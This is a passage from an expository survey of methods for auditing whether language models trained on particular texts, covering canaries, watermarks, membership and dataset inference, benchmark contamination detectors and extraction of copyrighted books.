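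$$\text{FPR} \le \frac{k}{|\mathcal{X}|}.$$

Any model produces one ranking of the strings, with at most $k$ of them in the top $k$. The owner was equally likely to draw any string, so the chance that the drawn string is in the top $k$ is at most $k/|\mathcal{X}|$. This holds for every model, so the auditor doesn't need to know which models the developer might have trained. A model can still be unusually confident about some string, but this would mislead the auditor only if the owner happened to draw that string.

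Suppose a news site gives each article a random nine-digit identifier, such as 456-844-200. If the published number ranks first among the billion possibilities, the chance of that result for a model that never trained on it is at most one in a billion. If it ranks three-millionth, the chance is at most 0.3 percent, which may still be worth reporting. An auditor who scores only 999 random alternatives can't get the bound below one in a thousand. If a publisher tests 10,000 articles and reports the one whose number came first, the bound rises to one in 100,000, because any of the 10,000 could have ranked first by chance.

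The proof requires only that the score not depend on which string was published. An auditor could therefore rank the strings by a probe's output instead of the loss, as long as nobody fitted the probe using the published string. White-box access may help here, because a better signal would detect more canaries without changing the bound on false accusations.

The bound limits false accusations but not misses, which are the test's main weakness. A model that has seen a nine-digit number once among trillions of tokens will probably not rank it high. Repeating the string helps, but developers remove repeated text, and a crawler may discard strings that look meaningless. The string also has to stay out of other people's writing. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a canary in a page's code, where readers won't see it and quote it. If another site copies the whole page, including its code,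 a high rank shows that the model saw some copy, but not which one.

A watermark spreads the random choice over a whole text. The owner uses a secret random key to divide the vocabulary into green and red lists, then has a language model write or rewrite the text with a slight preference for green words. A model trained on enough of this text picks up the preference, and the auditor counts the green words in its output. If half the vocabulary is green and the words are independent, 200 words should contain about 100 green ones, and 130 or more would occur by chance about once in 70,000 tries. Zhang and colleagues report that researchers can detect a watermark with high confidence when it covers as little as 5 percent of the training text. An author may be able to supply that share of a small fine-tuning dataset, but hardly any author could supply it for a web-scale corpus.

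Zhang and colleagues also accept the extraction of a long passage as proof, since a model is very unlikely to produce one by chance.

### When the model has seen a near-duplicate

Membership inference looks most convincing on fine-tuned models. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes an attack called EZ-MIA that focuses on the tokens a model predicts wrongly. On GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, it identified 66.3 percent of training texts at a false positive rate of 1 percent, compared with 17.5 percent for the best earlier method. But the false positive rate depends on which texts outside the training set an auditor tests, and near-duplicates of training texts are particularly difficult to classify correctly.

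Rezaei and Liu demonstrated this with image classifiers. They imagined a trial in which an auditor with white-box access presents a list of supposed training images, and the developer responds with similar images that were certainly not in the training data. Rezaei and Liu found such look-alikes by searching another dataset for images with nearly the same activations in the model's last hidden layer. For one classifier, an attack had a false positive rate of 0.003 percent on the auditor's own data but over 5 percent on the look-alikes, more than 1,800 times as high. The attacks they tested used the models' outputs, and they failed because images with almost the same activations in the last hidden layer also produce almost the same outputs. A probe reading that layer would also have trouble telling the images apart.

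Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, measured how near-duplicates affect membership inference in language models. They distinguish four cases: the training data contains the exact article, a near-duplicate, both, or neither. Auditors normally set their threshold by comparing the case with only the article to the case with neither. But a real corpus may well contain only the near-duplicate, because news sites reprint agency stories with small changes.

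They took 200 news articles with natural near-duplicates and 100 without, and fine-tuned 128 copies of Pythia 2.8B on different selections. The auditor was unrealistically well equipped, with a separate threshold for each article based on models trained with and without it. The threshold was meant to give a false positive rate of 1 percent. When only a near-duplicate was in the training data, the auditor wrongly flagged the article 99.7 percent of the time. A flag had been about 62 times as likely for a member as for a non-member in the absence of near-duplicates. In their presence it was equally likely for both, so it was no evidence at all. A simpler test, with one loss threshold for all articles and a nominal rate of 5 percent, gave these results:

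| In the training data | Flagged, threshold set without near-duplicates | Flagged, threshold set with near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5% | 5% or less |
| Only a near-duplicate | 88% | 5% |
| Only the article | 34% | 0% |
| Both | 99% | 17% |

Raising the threshold enough to stop near-duplicates from causing false positives also makes the test miss almost every document that was in the training set. EZ-MIA did somewhat better than the loss test, but at a nominal false positive rate of 5 percent it still flagged 63 percent of the articles that were absent from the training set and had near-duplicates in it. The loss test wrongly flagged only 1.2 percent of absent articles without near-duplicates.

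The overall error rate depends on how common near-duplicates are. If a share $\pi$ of the absent articles have one in the training data, then

$$\text{FPR} = (1-\pi)\,P_{\text{neither}} + \pi\,P_{\text{near-duplicate}},$$

where each $P$ is the share flagged in that world. With rates of 1 and 99.7 percent, it takes only one article in ten to raise the false positive rate from 1 percent to nearly 11. Deduplication did not solve the problem. Liu and colleagues removed texts that shared at least 80 percent of their five-token sequences and retrained the models, but the near-duplicates below that limit still led to false flags in 92 to 99 percent of cases at a nominal 5 percent.

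Being able to retrain the model doesn't solve this problem. The auditor here had models trained without the article and still made errors, because a corpus without the article may have no trace of the story or may contain a reprint. The article's exact wording does leave some additional trace. An auditor who knew that a near-duplicate was present could distinguish articles that were also in the data with an AUC of 0.75. But the auditor has to know which near-duplicates the developer used. In one test with eight near-duplicates, an auditor who had accounted for only one still had a false positive rate of 70 percent.

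The figures come from fine-tuned models, where every trace is strong, and I would not expect 99.7 percent from a model that saw a reprint once in pretraining. How much the error matters also depends on the claim. A news agency may only need to show that the model saw its story somewhere, and the scores separated models that had seen a near-duplicate from those that had seen neither version with an AUC of 0.98. Liu and colleagues advise auditors to make no claim about the exact text unless they can rule out near-duplicates. *What Really is a Member?* (Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues, 2025) shows that if near-duplicates are simply counted as members, someone who can add texts to the training data can make the tests do worse than guessing. It also proves that a more accurate test is easier to mislead in this way.

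### When the developer rewrites the text

The opposite error matters if a developer wants to avoid detection. In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) describe a dispute between a prosecutor who can query the model, an accused developer who may rewrite texts before training, and a judge who never sees the training data. They had other language models paraphrase the training texts and, for each passage, chose the version that best balanced similar meaning with different wording. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on either the originals or the paraphrases and tested the membership inference attacks on the originals.

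The strongest attack compared the model's loss with that of a reference model. On web pages, when fine-tuning trained only a small set of added weights, its AUC fell from 0.916 to 0.681 if the model had trained on paraphrases. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, the share of members it identified fell from 18.5 to 3.4 percent. The average AUC across eight attacks fell from 0.66–0.69, depending on the source, to 0.56–0.60. A word-count classifier without access to the model stayed near 0.5 throughout, so differences between the groups of texts don't explain the original scores. The attacks worked better after full fine-tuning, with AUCs of 0.7 to 0.8 even when the model had trained on paraphrases.

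The lower scores are in a sense correct, since the model never trained on the original wording, though Ertan and colleagues treat them as a failure of the attacks. But the developer did use the text, and lost little by rewriting it, since language models acting as judges rated the model trained on paraphrases at least as highly as the one trained on the originals. The result also fits the finding by Liu and colleagues that near-duplicates with almost entirely different wording led to false flags in only 10 percent of cases. These tests mostly respond to wording. A probe that responded to meaning might catch a paraphrase, but it would also be more likely to flag an independent report of the same event.

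### One document in OLMo 2

Banaei and colleagues came closest to the experiment that Zhang and colleagues call impossible. The Allen Institute for AI trained OLMo 2 1B on about 4 trillion tokens and then on another 50 billion in a stage called mid-training. Banaei and colleagues repeated the second stage with the same data in the same order, except that they replaced 0.135 percent of the tokens with documents of their own. These documents came from 7,814 pairs, nearly all matched for source, length and difficulty, and a coin flip decided which document in each pair went in. They used the institute's own model, which was trained on neither document, for comparison.

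The main results come from 4,832 pairs of documents that the model had not seen before. The model then trained on only one document from each pair, and only once. Training on a document lowered its loss by 0.0221 per token relative to its partner, making each token about 2 percent more probable. The loss fell more for the trained document than for its partner in 85.4 percent of pairs. With this many pairs, the results clearly show that a single exposure leaves a trace.

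A single document usually leaves too faint a trace to prove it was in the training set. The difference in loss between the model and its twin had an AUC of 0.767 but found only 3.8 percent of members at a false positive rate of 1 percent. If one document in 500 is a member, more than 99 percent of flags at that threshold are false. Correcting for the noise in each document's score and setting a separate threshold for each source raised the share found to 31.4 percent, although it was only 12.5 percent for long arXiv papers. Without a reference model, no test found more than 1.6 percent. For arXiv papers, the share found rose with repetition, from 6 percent at one copy to 41 percent at four and 79 percent at eight, but the higher figures are rough because there were only about 100 pairs at each level above one copy.

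The study also suggests that the bad-model example exaggerates the role of luck. Two of the institute's own runs, trained on the same data in different orders, typically differed by about 0.0075 per token on documents that neither was trained on. That is a third of the average effect of training on a document once. The bigger problem was that inserting text also affected the results for documents left out of training. Most of the inserted text came from arXiv, and the arXiv papers left out gained 0.0421 per token over the twin, nearly twice the 0.0232 that inserting a document added for that document. An auditor who compared the two models on a single arXiv paper would mostly be measuring whether one of them had been trained on more papers like it.

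Banaei and colleagues did not test activations or gradients, so an internal signal might do better. Their twin and matched pairs would be a good test of this. The trace does survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant, with 89 percent of the average effect remaining.

### Testing many documents at once

The best reply to Zhang and colleagues is that owners rarely care about a single document. A newspaper has thousands of articles, and a signal too faint to identify one of them can become clear in the average. Suppose that the average difference between members and their matched partners is $d$ standard deviations. The number of pairs needed to detect it 80 percent of the time, with a false positive rate of 5 percent, is roughly

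$$n = \left(\frac{1.645 + 0.842}{d}\right)^2,$$

where 1.645 comes from the false positive rate and 0.842 from the chance of detection. In the OLMo 2 study $d$ was 0.71, which gives 13 pairs, and Banaei and colleagues confirmed this by drawing random sets of 13. A false positive rate of 5 percent is high for an accusation, but one in a thousand replaces 1.645 with 3.09 and still requires only 31 pairs. With a realistic reference model, the published version from before mid-training, they needed 87 pairs even at 5 percent.

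Maini and colleagues call this approach dataset inference. The owner provides texts that the developer may have used and private texts of the same kind. An auditor computes 52 membership scores for each text, fits a regression on one part of the two sets to learn which scores separate them, and tests whether the averages differ on the rest. With Pythia 12B and 1,000 texts from each set, the test detected training on all 20 parts of the Pile at a threshold of 0.1. It raised no false alarm when the model had trained on neither set. Later methods need less access. *Hey, That's My Data!* (2025) needs only the words a model outputs and measures how they change after fine-tuning on part of the disputed data. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) also works without probabilities, but not when the developer used fewer than half of the texts.

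Dataset inference has the same weakness as the single-document version, and a larger sample makes it worse. Averaging over more texts reduces random noise but not a systematic difference between the two sets, so that difference becomes more statistically significant. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 arXiv papers that had never been in the training data with StackExchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as members more than 99.9 percent of the time. Maini and colleagues avoided this problem because the Pile's training and validation sets come from the same source. An author whose private texts are rough drafts can't avoid it this way, because drafts differ systematically from published work.

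Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models*, try to keep the statistical guarantee while still naming individual texts. They compare each disputed text with $n$ texts known to be outside the training data and compute

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of known non-members that look at least as much like members}}{n + 1}.$$

A standard correction for multiple tests then selects a list in which the expected share of false entries stays below a chosen limit. With a limit of 5 percent, the actual share on WikiMIA was 4.94 percent. The method works with any score, including one from inside the model. But the guarantee holds only if the known non-members resemble the non-members among the disputed texts. On WikiMIA they do, because both come from recent pages, but recent texts would be a poor match for older disputed ones. Even with well-matched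 texts, the list may be empty. When Banaei and colleagues used the same kind of correction at 5 percent, the plain difference in loss identified no members, even when half the candidates were members.

### Identifiers that are already in the documents

Dataset inference lacks comparison texts that are certain to match. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (Rossi, Marek and colleagues, 2026) points out that many web pages already contain random strings, such as shortened links, cryptocurrency addresses and hashes, which are codes that programmers use to identify files. Because the rule that generates them is public, an auditor can produce any number of equally likely alternatives years after publication, and so use the original strings as canaries even though nobody planned them.

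Rossi and colleagues took 100 such identifiers from each disputed dataset and generated 127 alternatives for each. A classifier combined several membership scores to rank each real identifier among its alternatives. If the model never saw the data, every rank from 1 to 128 is equally likely, so the auditor tests whether the ranks depart from that pattern. For three Pythia models and OLMo 7B, the test gave p-values below 0.01 for every part of the training data tested, and between 0.066 and 0.96 for data the models had not seen.

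On identifiers from StackExchange, no single score separated real from generated strings in Pythia 12B with an AUC above 0.508, yet the combined test gave a p-value of 0.0001. The classifier may have combined several faint signals, or it may have relied on a small difference between real and generated strings, which would produce the same result on unseen data. Rossi and colleagues found that a mistake as small as the wrong capitalization causes false positives. The unseen data in their combined test on the Pile came from GitHub and the Pile as a whole, not from StackExchange alone.

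The ranking lemma also requires that the identifier appear nowhere else in the training data. Programmers copy hashes and links from page to page, so a low p-value may show only that the developer trained on some page containing them. An auditor would first have to search the web for other copies and keep only the identifiers that appear nowhere else. A novel rarely contains such a string, so its author would have had to add one before publication.

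## Detecting benchmark questions in the training data

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of how well models write software, and advised other developers to stop too. The benchmark consists of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. A model gets the description of an issue and the code from before the fix, and passes if its own fix satisfies tests it never sees. OpenAI gave two reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The first was that many of the tests were faulty. Reviewers audited 138 tasks that an earlier model did not reliably solve and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. The second was that models had seen some of the tasks and their solutions in training.

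All the evidence for contamination came from text that models wrote. OpenAI first noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required an "edit_only" parameter that the task description didn't specify, and in its written reasoning, the model placed that parameter in roughly the right version of the software. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task, changing its approach over 15 turns, while another model judged how much task-specific detail the answers revealed. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a fix, including its line numbers, from the task's ID.

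Some of these examples are stronger evidence of memorization than others. GPT-5.2 was given a hint that a login function "shouldn't make a database query when username is None", and a competent programmer could guess much of the fix from that, but line numbers are much harder to guess. OpenAI does not report how many of the 500 tasks the models could recite, so the examples show that contamination occurred but not how much it raised the scores. The fixes are also public on GitHub, so a model that recites one may never have seen the benchmark's own files. That would weaken an accusation that the benchmark was copied, but it hardly matters for the score, since the model has seen the answer either way.

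OpenAI could have examined GPT-5.2's activations, but reports no evidence from them. Internal signals would be most useful where recitation fails, for example when a model has trained on a question but cannot reproduce its wording.

### Answers that form early

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LogitTrace*, propose a detector for that situation. Normally a model converts only the last layer's activations into token probabilities, by multiplying them by a matrix $W$. LogitTrace applies the same matrix to the activation vector $h_l$ after every layer $l$, at the point where the model is about to answer a mathematics problem:

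$$p_l = \text{softmax}(h_l W).$$

This gives a provisional answer at each depth. He and colleagues keep only the tokens that stand for digits and rescale their probabilities to sum to 1:

$$p_l(d) = \frac{\sum_{t \in V_d} p_l(t)}{\sum_{i=0}^{9}\sum_{t \in V_i} p_l(t)},$$

where $V_d$ is the set of tokens for digit $d$. If a layer gives "7" a probability of 0.02 and all other digits together 0.02, the rescaled probability of 7 is 0.5. To the ten digit probabilities they add the largest of them and the entropy, which is high when the probabilities are spread out. These twelve numbers, with their changes from one layer to the next, form a trajectory, which a small neural network classifies as contaminated or clean. The expected sign of contamination is early commitment, meaning that the model settles on a digit in the early or middle layers instead of gradually approaching one.

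On four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, LogitTrace had an AUC between 0.905 and 0.982 for problems in their original wording. On rephrased problems with Qwen-2.5-7B, it flagged 63.1 percent of the contaminated ones and 2.2 percent of the clean ones. A test of whether the model could complete the text exactly flagged 16.7 and 3.7 percent, respectively. Translating the problems into French reduced LogitTrace's detection rate for that model to 20.0 percent. The paper's tables are inconsistent in places. For Qwen-3-8B on lightly altered problems, one lists a detection rate of 64.4 percent and another lists 90.0 percent.

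These figures depend on how the problems were labeled. Nobody outside the companies knows what the models trained on, so He and colleagues called a problem contaminated if the model could complete its text exactly from a partial version. They took these problems from Math500 and from the 1983 to 2024 editions of the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The clean problems came from AIME 2025, LiveMathBench and Minerva Math, which they describe as newer than the models. But *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) traces Minerva Math to a 2022 paper, which is older than all four models. The completion test also flagged between 8.7 and 14.4 percent of the problems labeled clean. Either some of these had leaked or models can sometimes complete problems they have not seen, and both possibilities make the labels less reliable.

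The two classes also come largely from different benchmarks. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, while Minerva Math contains undergraduate science problems with other kinds of answers. A classifier that uses digit probabilities could learn that difference. He and colleagues report no blind baseline. The false positive rates in their comparison of classifiers (5.56, 16.67 and 87.04 percent) are consistent with a test set of only 54 clean problems, in which case the lowest rate would mean three errors.

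They argue that the sequence of layers is essential, because a classifier that averaged each measurement over all the layers did no better than guessing. But they report that they had already rescaled every measurement to average zero over the layers of each text. The averaging classifier therefore received only zeros, so its failure doesn't show whether the sequence matters.

In a controlled experiment that avoids the doubtful labels, He and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on a set of target problems for 32 passes, using LoRA, which trains a set of added weights. The unchanged detector flagged 2.2 percent of these problems before fine-tuning. Afterwards it flagged 14.9 percent with the smallest set of added weights and 45.1 percent with the largest. With the largest set, the model could complete 78.5 percent of the problems exactly. Training on the problems evidently moves the signal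 in the expected direction, although the detector still missed more than half of them. The experiment did not include similar problems left out of the fine-tuning, which it needed to support He and colleagues' claim of causal evidence of exposure, because 32 passes over mathematics problems may change how the model processes any mathematics problem.

Early commitment could also mean that a question is easy. When He and colleagues applied a detector to the mathematics questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, it flagged 94.9 percent of them, and the model's accuracy on these was 33 percentage points higher than on the rest. They take this as support for the detector, but a detector of easy questions would produce the same pattern.

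### Subtracting what the text gives away

Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, tries to remove such alternative explanations. The starting point is a probe that separates the benchmark's questions from reference questions that the model has not seen. Its accuracy at layer $l$ is $A_l$. A second classifier gets only nuisance features, which differ between the two sets for reasons other than memorization: statistics of words and characters, plus the probabilities that an independent model gives the same text. If its accuracy is $A_{\text{nuis}}$, the excess separability is

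$$\Delta_l = A_l - A_{\text{nuis}}.$$

If a probe is right 60 percent of the time and the nuisance classifier is right 56 percent of the time, the probe's excess is 4 points. In simulations with no contamination, the false positive rate of this measure rose from 3 to 99 percent as the number of nuisance features increased from 96 to 1,200. The nuisance classifier tends to do worse on new examples when it has to fit more features to the same few training examples, which makes the probe look better by comparison.

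Braun therefore compares layers with each other, using weights $w_l$ that add up to zero. The nuisance accuracy then cancels:

$$\sum_l w_l\,(A_l - A_{\text{nuis}}) = \sum_l w_l\,A_l.$$

The result measures how the probe's accuracy changes with depth. But accuracy can change with depth even when the model has memorized nothing, so Braun measures that change too. A placebo probe separates two groups of reference questions, chosen to differ on the surface about as much as the benchmark and the reference set do. The final statistic is

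$$T = \sum_l w_l\,(A_l - A_l^{\text{placebo}}).$$

If the real probe gains 5 points between an early and a middle layer and the placebo probe gains 3, the 2-point difference may be a trace of memorization. To get a p-value, Braun shuffles the labels many times and refits the probe each time. The activations come from the text before the answer, because a probe given activations from the correct answer could detect that the model finds that answer likely instead of detecting memorization.

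None of this helps unless the reference questions are exchangeable with the questions being tested, meaning that nobody could tell from a question's text which set it belonged to. A random draw guarantees this, but holding out one text at a time, as Rupa and Andy did, does not. Other researchers had already trained a model with 1.4 billion weights on a random selection of questions from PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, and published both the model and the complete file. The questions they withheld come from the same writers and the same period as those they injected into the training data, and chance alone decided which were injected. If the model had trained on neither group, swapping the labels "injected" and "withheld" would make no systematic difference, which is what the shuffling test assumes. Braun's nuisance classifier was right 50.8 to 51.5 percent of the time on this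 split, compared with about 85.5 percent on WikiMIA.

### How many repetitions a probe can detect

A negative result is hard to interpret without knowing what the test could have found. Braun proposes to report a detection floor: the smallest number of copies in the training data that the test would detect 80 percent of the time, at a false positive rate of 5 percent and with a given number of questions. To find it, an auditor would train models with between 0 and 32 copies of randomly chosen questions and fit a curve to the results,

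$$T(m) = \gamma\,(1 - e^{-\beta m}),$$

where $m$ is the number of copies, $\gamma$ the highest value that $T$ approaches and $\beta$ how fast it gets there. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $\gamma$ is 0.05, $\beta$ is 0.1, and the test needs an average $T$ of 0.03 to succeed 80 percent of the time. Nine copies would give just under 0.03 and ten would give 0.032, so the floor would be ten. A negative result would then say little about a benchmark that appeared twice in the training data.

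Braun has not measured this floor. The paper includes a table of scores for different numbers of copies, but Braun states that the values are made up to illustrate the format.

| Experiment | Status | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated activations from two artificial models | Run | The corrected test kept false positives near the intended rate |
| Two Pythia models, training and held-out text from the Pile (four audits) | Run | No contamination detected |
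| The same models on WikiMIA (two audits) | Run | No verdict, because the sets were not exchangeable |
| PIQA questions injected 7 or 50 times (four audits) | Run | No contamination detected |
| Models trained with 0 to 32 copies, to find the detection floor | Designed only | |
| GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, against its newly written twin GSM1k | Designed only | |
| Whether the signal fades as training continues | Designed only | |
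| Checks with other kinds of probe and other settings | Designed only | |

The PIQA audits matter most because the model had certainly trained on the injected questions. For both 7 and 50 copies, Braun ran the probe on the question alone and on the full record. One of the two audits with 7 copies gave a p-value of 0.0075, but neither audit with 50 copies was significant. Braun then found that the placebo correction was noisy. When it was re-estimated with different random splits, its standard deviation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the shuffled results. Including this noise raised the p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

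The extra noise also makes the test less sensitive than the simulations suggested, so it may have missed a faint trace. However, an auditor doesn't need the placebo correction on a random split, because the two sets don't differ systematically. Braun notes that the supposed detection disappeared without the correction. An earlier activation probe did little better on models whose training data contained questions from two other benchmarks, with AUCs of 0.540 for questions injected once and 0.519 for questions injected twice.

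### Reasoning models after further training

Developers train current models in several stages, and a trace left by one stage may not survive the next. In a study mainly about reasoning models, Wang and colleagues trained models on a random half of the questions from six benchmarks and tested whether ten detectors could tell that half from the other. Some could at first. After further training, most detectors became weaker and several were close to guessing, yet the models kept most of the score gain that came from seeing the questions. When Wang and colleagues contaminated models that were already good at reasoning, nearly all the detectors performed close to chance from the start.

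The likely reason in the second case is that the models also became more confident on similar questions they had not seen. A detector that tests for unusual confidence on the training questions would then find none. This affects how to interpret any negative result, because most detectors rely on the assumption that a contaminated model has stored particular questions. All ten detectors used the models' outputs or probabilities, so the study does not show whether activations would have revealed more. LogitTrace might have the same problem, since it also tests for a form of confidence.

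### Questions with a watermark

Besides adding canaries, the publisher of a new benchmark can prepare for contamination by watermarking the questions, as *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) proposes. A language model rephrases every question with a preference for green tokens, as with watermarks for ordinary text. Here the secret key and the two preceding tokens determine which half of the vocabulary is green at each position. One of the paper's rephrased questions reads "What factor, aside from an object's mass, determines its acceleration?", and 73 percent of its tokens are green.

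To test a model, the publisher feeds it the questions and records which token the model considers most likely at every position. A model that has never seen the questions bases each prediction on the preceding words, and the key makes that prediction green or red as if by a coin flip. A model that trained on the questions tends to repeat their wording, and so predicts green slightly more often. After removing repeated combinations, the publisher counts $s$ green predictions among $N$ and computes

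$$p = \Pr\left[\text{Binomial}(N, \tfrac{1}{2}) \ge s\right].$$

In one case only 53 percent of about 47,000 predictions were green, but a model not trained on the watermark would have about a $10^{-39}$ chance of producing that many.

Sander and colleagues trained models with a billion weights on 10 billion tokens and inserted three watermarked benchmarks a known number of times. They measured the gain in accuracy using a different question format from the one in training.

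| Copies | ARC-Easy: gain, p-value | ARC-Challenge: gain, p-value | MMLU subset: gain, p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0.5 | 0, 0.5 | 0, 0.13 |
| 4 | 4.3 points, 0.001 | 3.1 points, 0.06 | 5.1 points, 0.000002 |
| 8 | 9.5 points, 0.000003 | 9.9 points, 0.00003 | 10.2 points, below $10^{-12}$ |
| 16 | 18.2 points, below $10^{-12}$ | 24.9 points, below $10^{-12}$ | 23.5 points, below $10^{-12}$ |

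The test gives stronger evidence of contamination as the benchmark score becomes more inflated. On ARC-Challenge, which has the fewest tokens, four copies in the training data were not enough for a clear result. Sander and colleagues mistakenly describe the p-value as an upper bound on the probability that the model is uncontaminated. It is the probability of seeing at least this many green predictions if the model is uncontaminated.

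Unlike a probe, the watermark test needs no labeled examples, and its false positive rate follows from the random key. It needs only the model's predictions, so a company can run it on a closed model without releasing the weights. But nobody can add a watermark to a benchmark already in circulation. Watermarking also requires rephrasing the questions, which mathematics and code leave little freedom to do, and one physics question lost the facts needed to answer it. Sander and colleagues designed the test for accidental contamination and concede that a determined developer could evade it.

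For benchmarks without a watermark, Braun describes a test that uses the order of the questions. If a model gives the published order of a benchmark file a higher probability than shuffled orders, it has probably seen the file. This test also gives a valid p-value from the model's output alone, but it misses questions that entered the training data one at a time.

### Discarding a score and accusing a developer

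Internal signals are more likely to work here than in a dispute over one article. The publisher of a benchmark can write 2,000 questions, release a random half and keep the rest private. If the two halves later produce different probe scores, the difference can't come from style or date, and shuffling the "released" and "private" labels gives a valid p-value whatever the probe measures. As in dataset inference, the test also covers the whole set, so even a faint signal may be useful. If the publisher held nothing back, someone can write a matching set afterwards, as happened with GSM1k, but then has to show that the two sets are comparable. For SWE-bench Verified, holding back tasks would not have been enough, because the fixes were already public.

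A developer checking its own model has the weights and often the training data, and can compare the model with earlier versions. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a way to make this comparison for fine-tuning, by measuring how much training changes the similarities among the model's representations of the questions. Outsiders often lack the earlier version this method requires.

Errors also do less harm here. If a test with a false positive rate of 5 percent wrongly flags a benchmark, the developer discards a good score and uses other questions. The same rate would be much too high for a claim that the developer had copied someone's work. Errors are more serious when an outsider publicly disqualifies a competitor's score, because that is close to an accusation. Braun also warns that the probe would not withstand a developer who wanted to hide contamination. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a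 survey of evaluation failures, recommends that contamination auditors record what kind of leak they looked for, what access they had, which texts they used to calibrate the detector and how often it flags clean material.

Held-back questions also allow a simpler test, which compares the model's accuracy on the two halves. With 1,000 questions in each half and accuracy near 50 percent, chance typically produces a gap of about 2 points, so a gap of 6 would be strong evidence of an inflated score. The gap would also estimate the inflation directly, which no probe does. According to Braun, some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, which could mean that they had memorized GSM8K's questions, that they had adapted to its style, or that the new questions were harder. A reliable internal signal could help to decide between these explanations, but on the random PIQA split, Braun's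 probe did not find even questions that the model had seen 50 times.

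## Extracting books from language models

An auditor can also try to extract the text from the model without a classifier. If a model continues the opening of a chapter with the next two pages word for word, anyone can check the output against the book. Extraction has therefore become the main evidence in disputes over books, and researchers have measured it for hundreds of titles.

### The probability of an exact continuation

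The older test splits a training passage into a prefix and a suffix. The auditor prompts the model with the prefix, takes the most probable token at every step (greedy decoding), and checks whether the result equals the suffix. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* that this test gives only a yes or no for a single query. Most programs pick tokens partly at random, so the same prompt leads to different texts. A model that slightly prefers one wrong word fails the greedy test, even if it would produce the true suffix in a third of random attempts.

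Probabilistic extraction measures how often the suffix would appear. For a passage of 100 tokens, with the first 50 as the prompt, the probability of the exact suffix is

$$p = \prod_{t=51}^{100} P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

One pass through the model gives the auditor the probabilities of all 50 tokens in the suffix, and their product is the probability of the whole suffix. This product can be small even when each token is likely. If every token has a probability of 0.9, the suffix has a probability of about 0.5 percent. At 0.5 per token, it is below $10^{-15}$.

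The chance of seeing the suffix at least once in $n$ independent attempts is $1-(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to a desired confidence $c$ and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{\log(1-c)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

If a model has a 1 percent chance of producing a suffix each time the prompt is run, the number of runs $n$ needed for a 99 percent chance of getting it at least once is $\log 0.01 / \log 0.99$, or about 458. Without the book, however, someone who ran the prompt that many times could not tell which of the answers was the real passage.

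### Sliding along a book

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, applied this measure to whole books. They took a window of 100 tokens, computed the probability of its second half given its first, moved the window forward by ten characters and repeated this to the end. *The Great Gatsby* has about 27,000 such windows. They counted a suffix as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1 percent, which requires an average of about 87 percent per token. A book's coverage is then

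$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{characters inside at least one extracted suffix}}{\text{characters in the book}}.$$

Each character falls within roughly 20 overlapping suffixes and counts as covered if extraction succeeds for any one of them. The suffixes overlap because outsiders don't know how the developer split the book for training. Coverage doesn't mean that the model would generate the whole book in one run. Every prompt is text from the book, so a person using this method would need half the book to obtain the other half.

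The study covers 14 models with published weights and 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that Meta and other developers used for training. Cooper and colleagues drew 100 of the books at random and chose the other 100, which include popular titles and works by authors who were suing Meta.

### Most books, and a few that one model holds almost whole

All three models were trained on Books3. Llama 3.1 70B, which memorized the most, reproduced only about 0.6 percent of random passages from it. The model's coverage was below 2 percent for most of the 200 books, but it was 96.3 percent for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and the model had also memorized nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*. The next table gives the coverage of two books at required probabilities above 0.1 percent.

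| Book and model | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter*, Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| *Harry Potter*, Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| *Harry Potter*, Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| *Sandman Slim*, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| *Sandman Slim*, Llama 1 65B | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| *Sandman Slim*, Pythia 12B | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

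*Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta, was in the same collection as *Harry Potter*, yet one model memorized nearly all of *Harry Potter* and almost none of Kadrey's book. Popularity probably explains much of this difference, since text from a famous book also appears on many websites. Consistent with this, Llama 3.1 70B had not memorized the editor's foreword in the Books3 copy of *1984*.

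Coverage also depends on which developer trained the model. *The Alchemist*, one of the randomly drawn books, had 49.1 percent coverage in Llama 3.1 70B but only 3.9 and 5.8 percent in models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba. An auditor therefore can't infer much about one book from another, or about one model from another. Cooper and colleagues conclude that class actions are a poor fit for claims about memorization, because each author's claim depends on tests of that author's book. Mark Lemley, a coauthor of the paper, has represented AI companies in copyright cases, but the figures support this conclusion.

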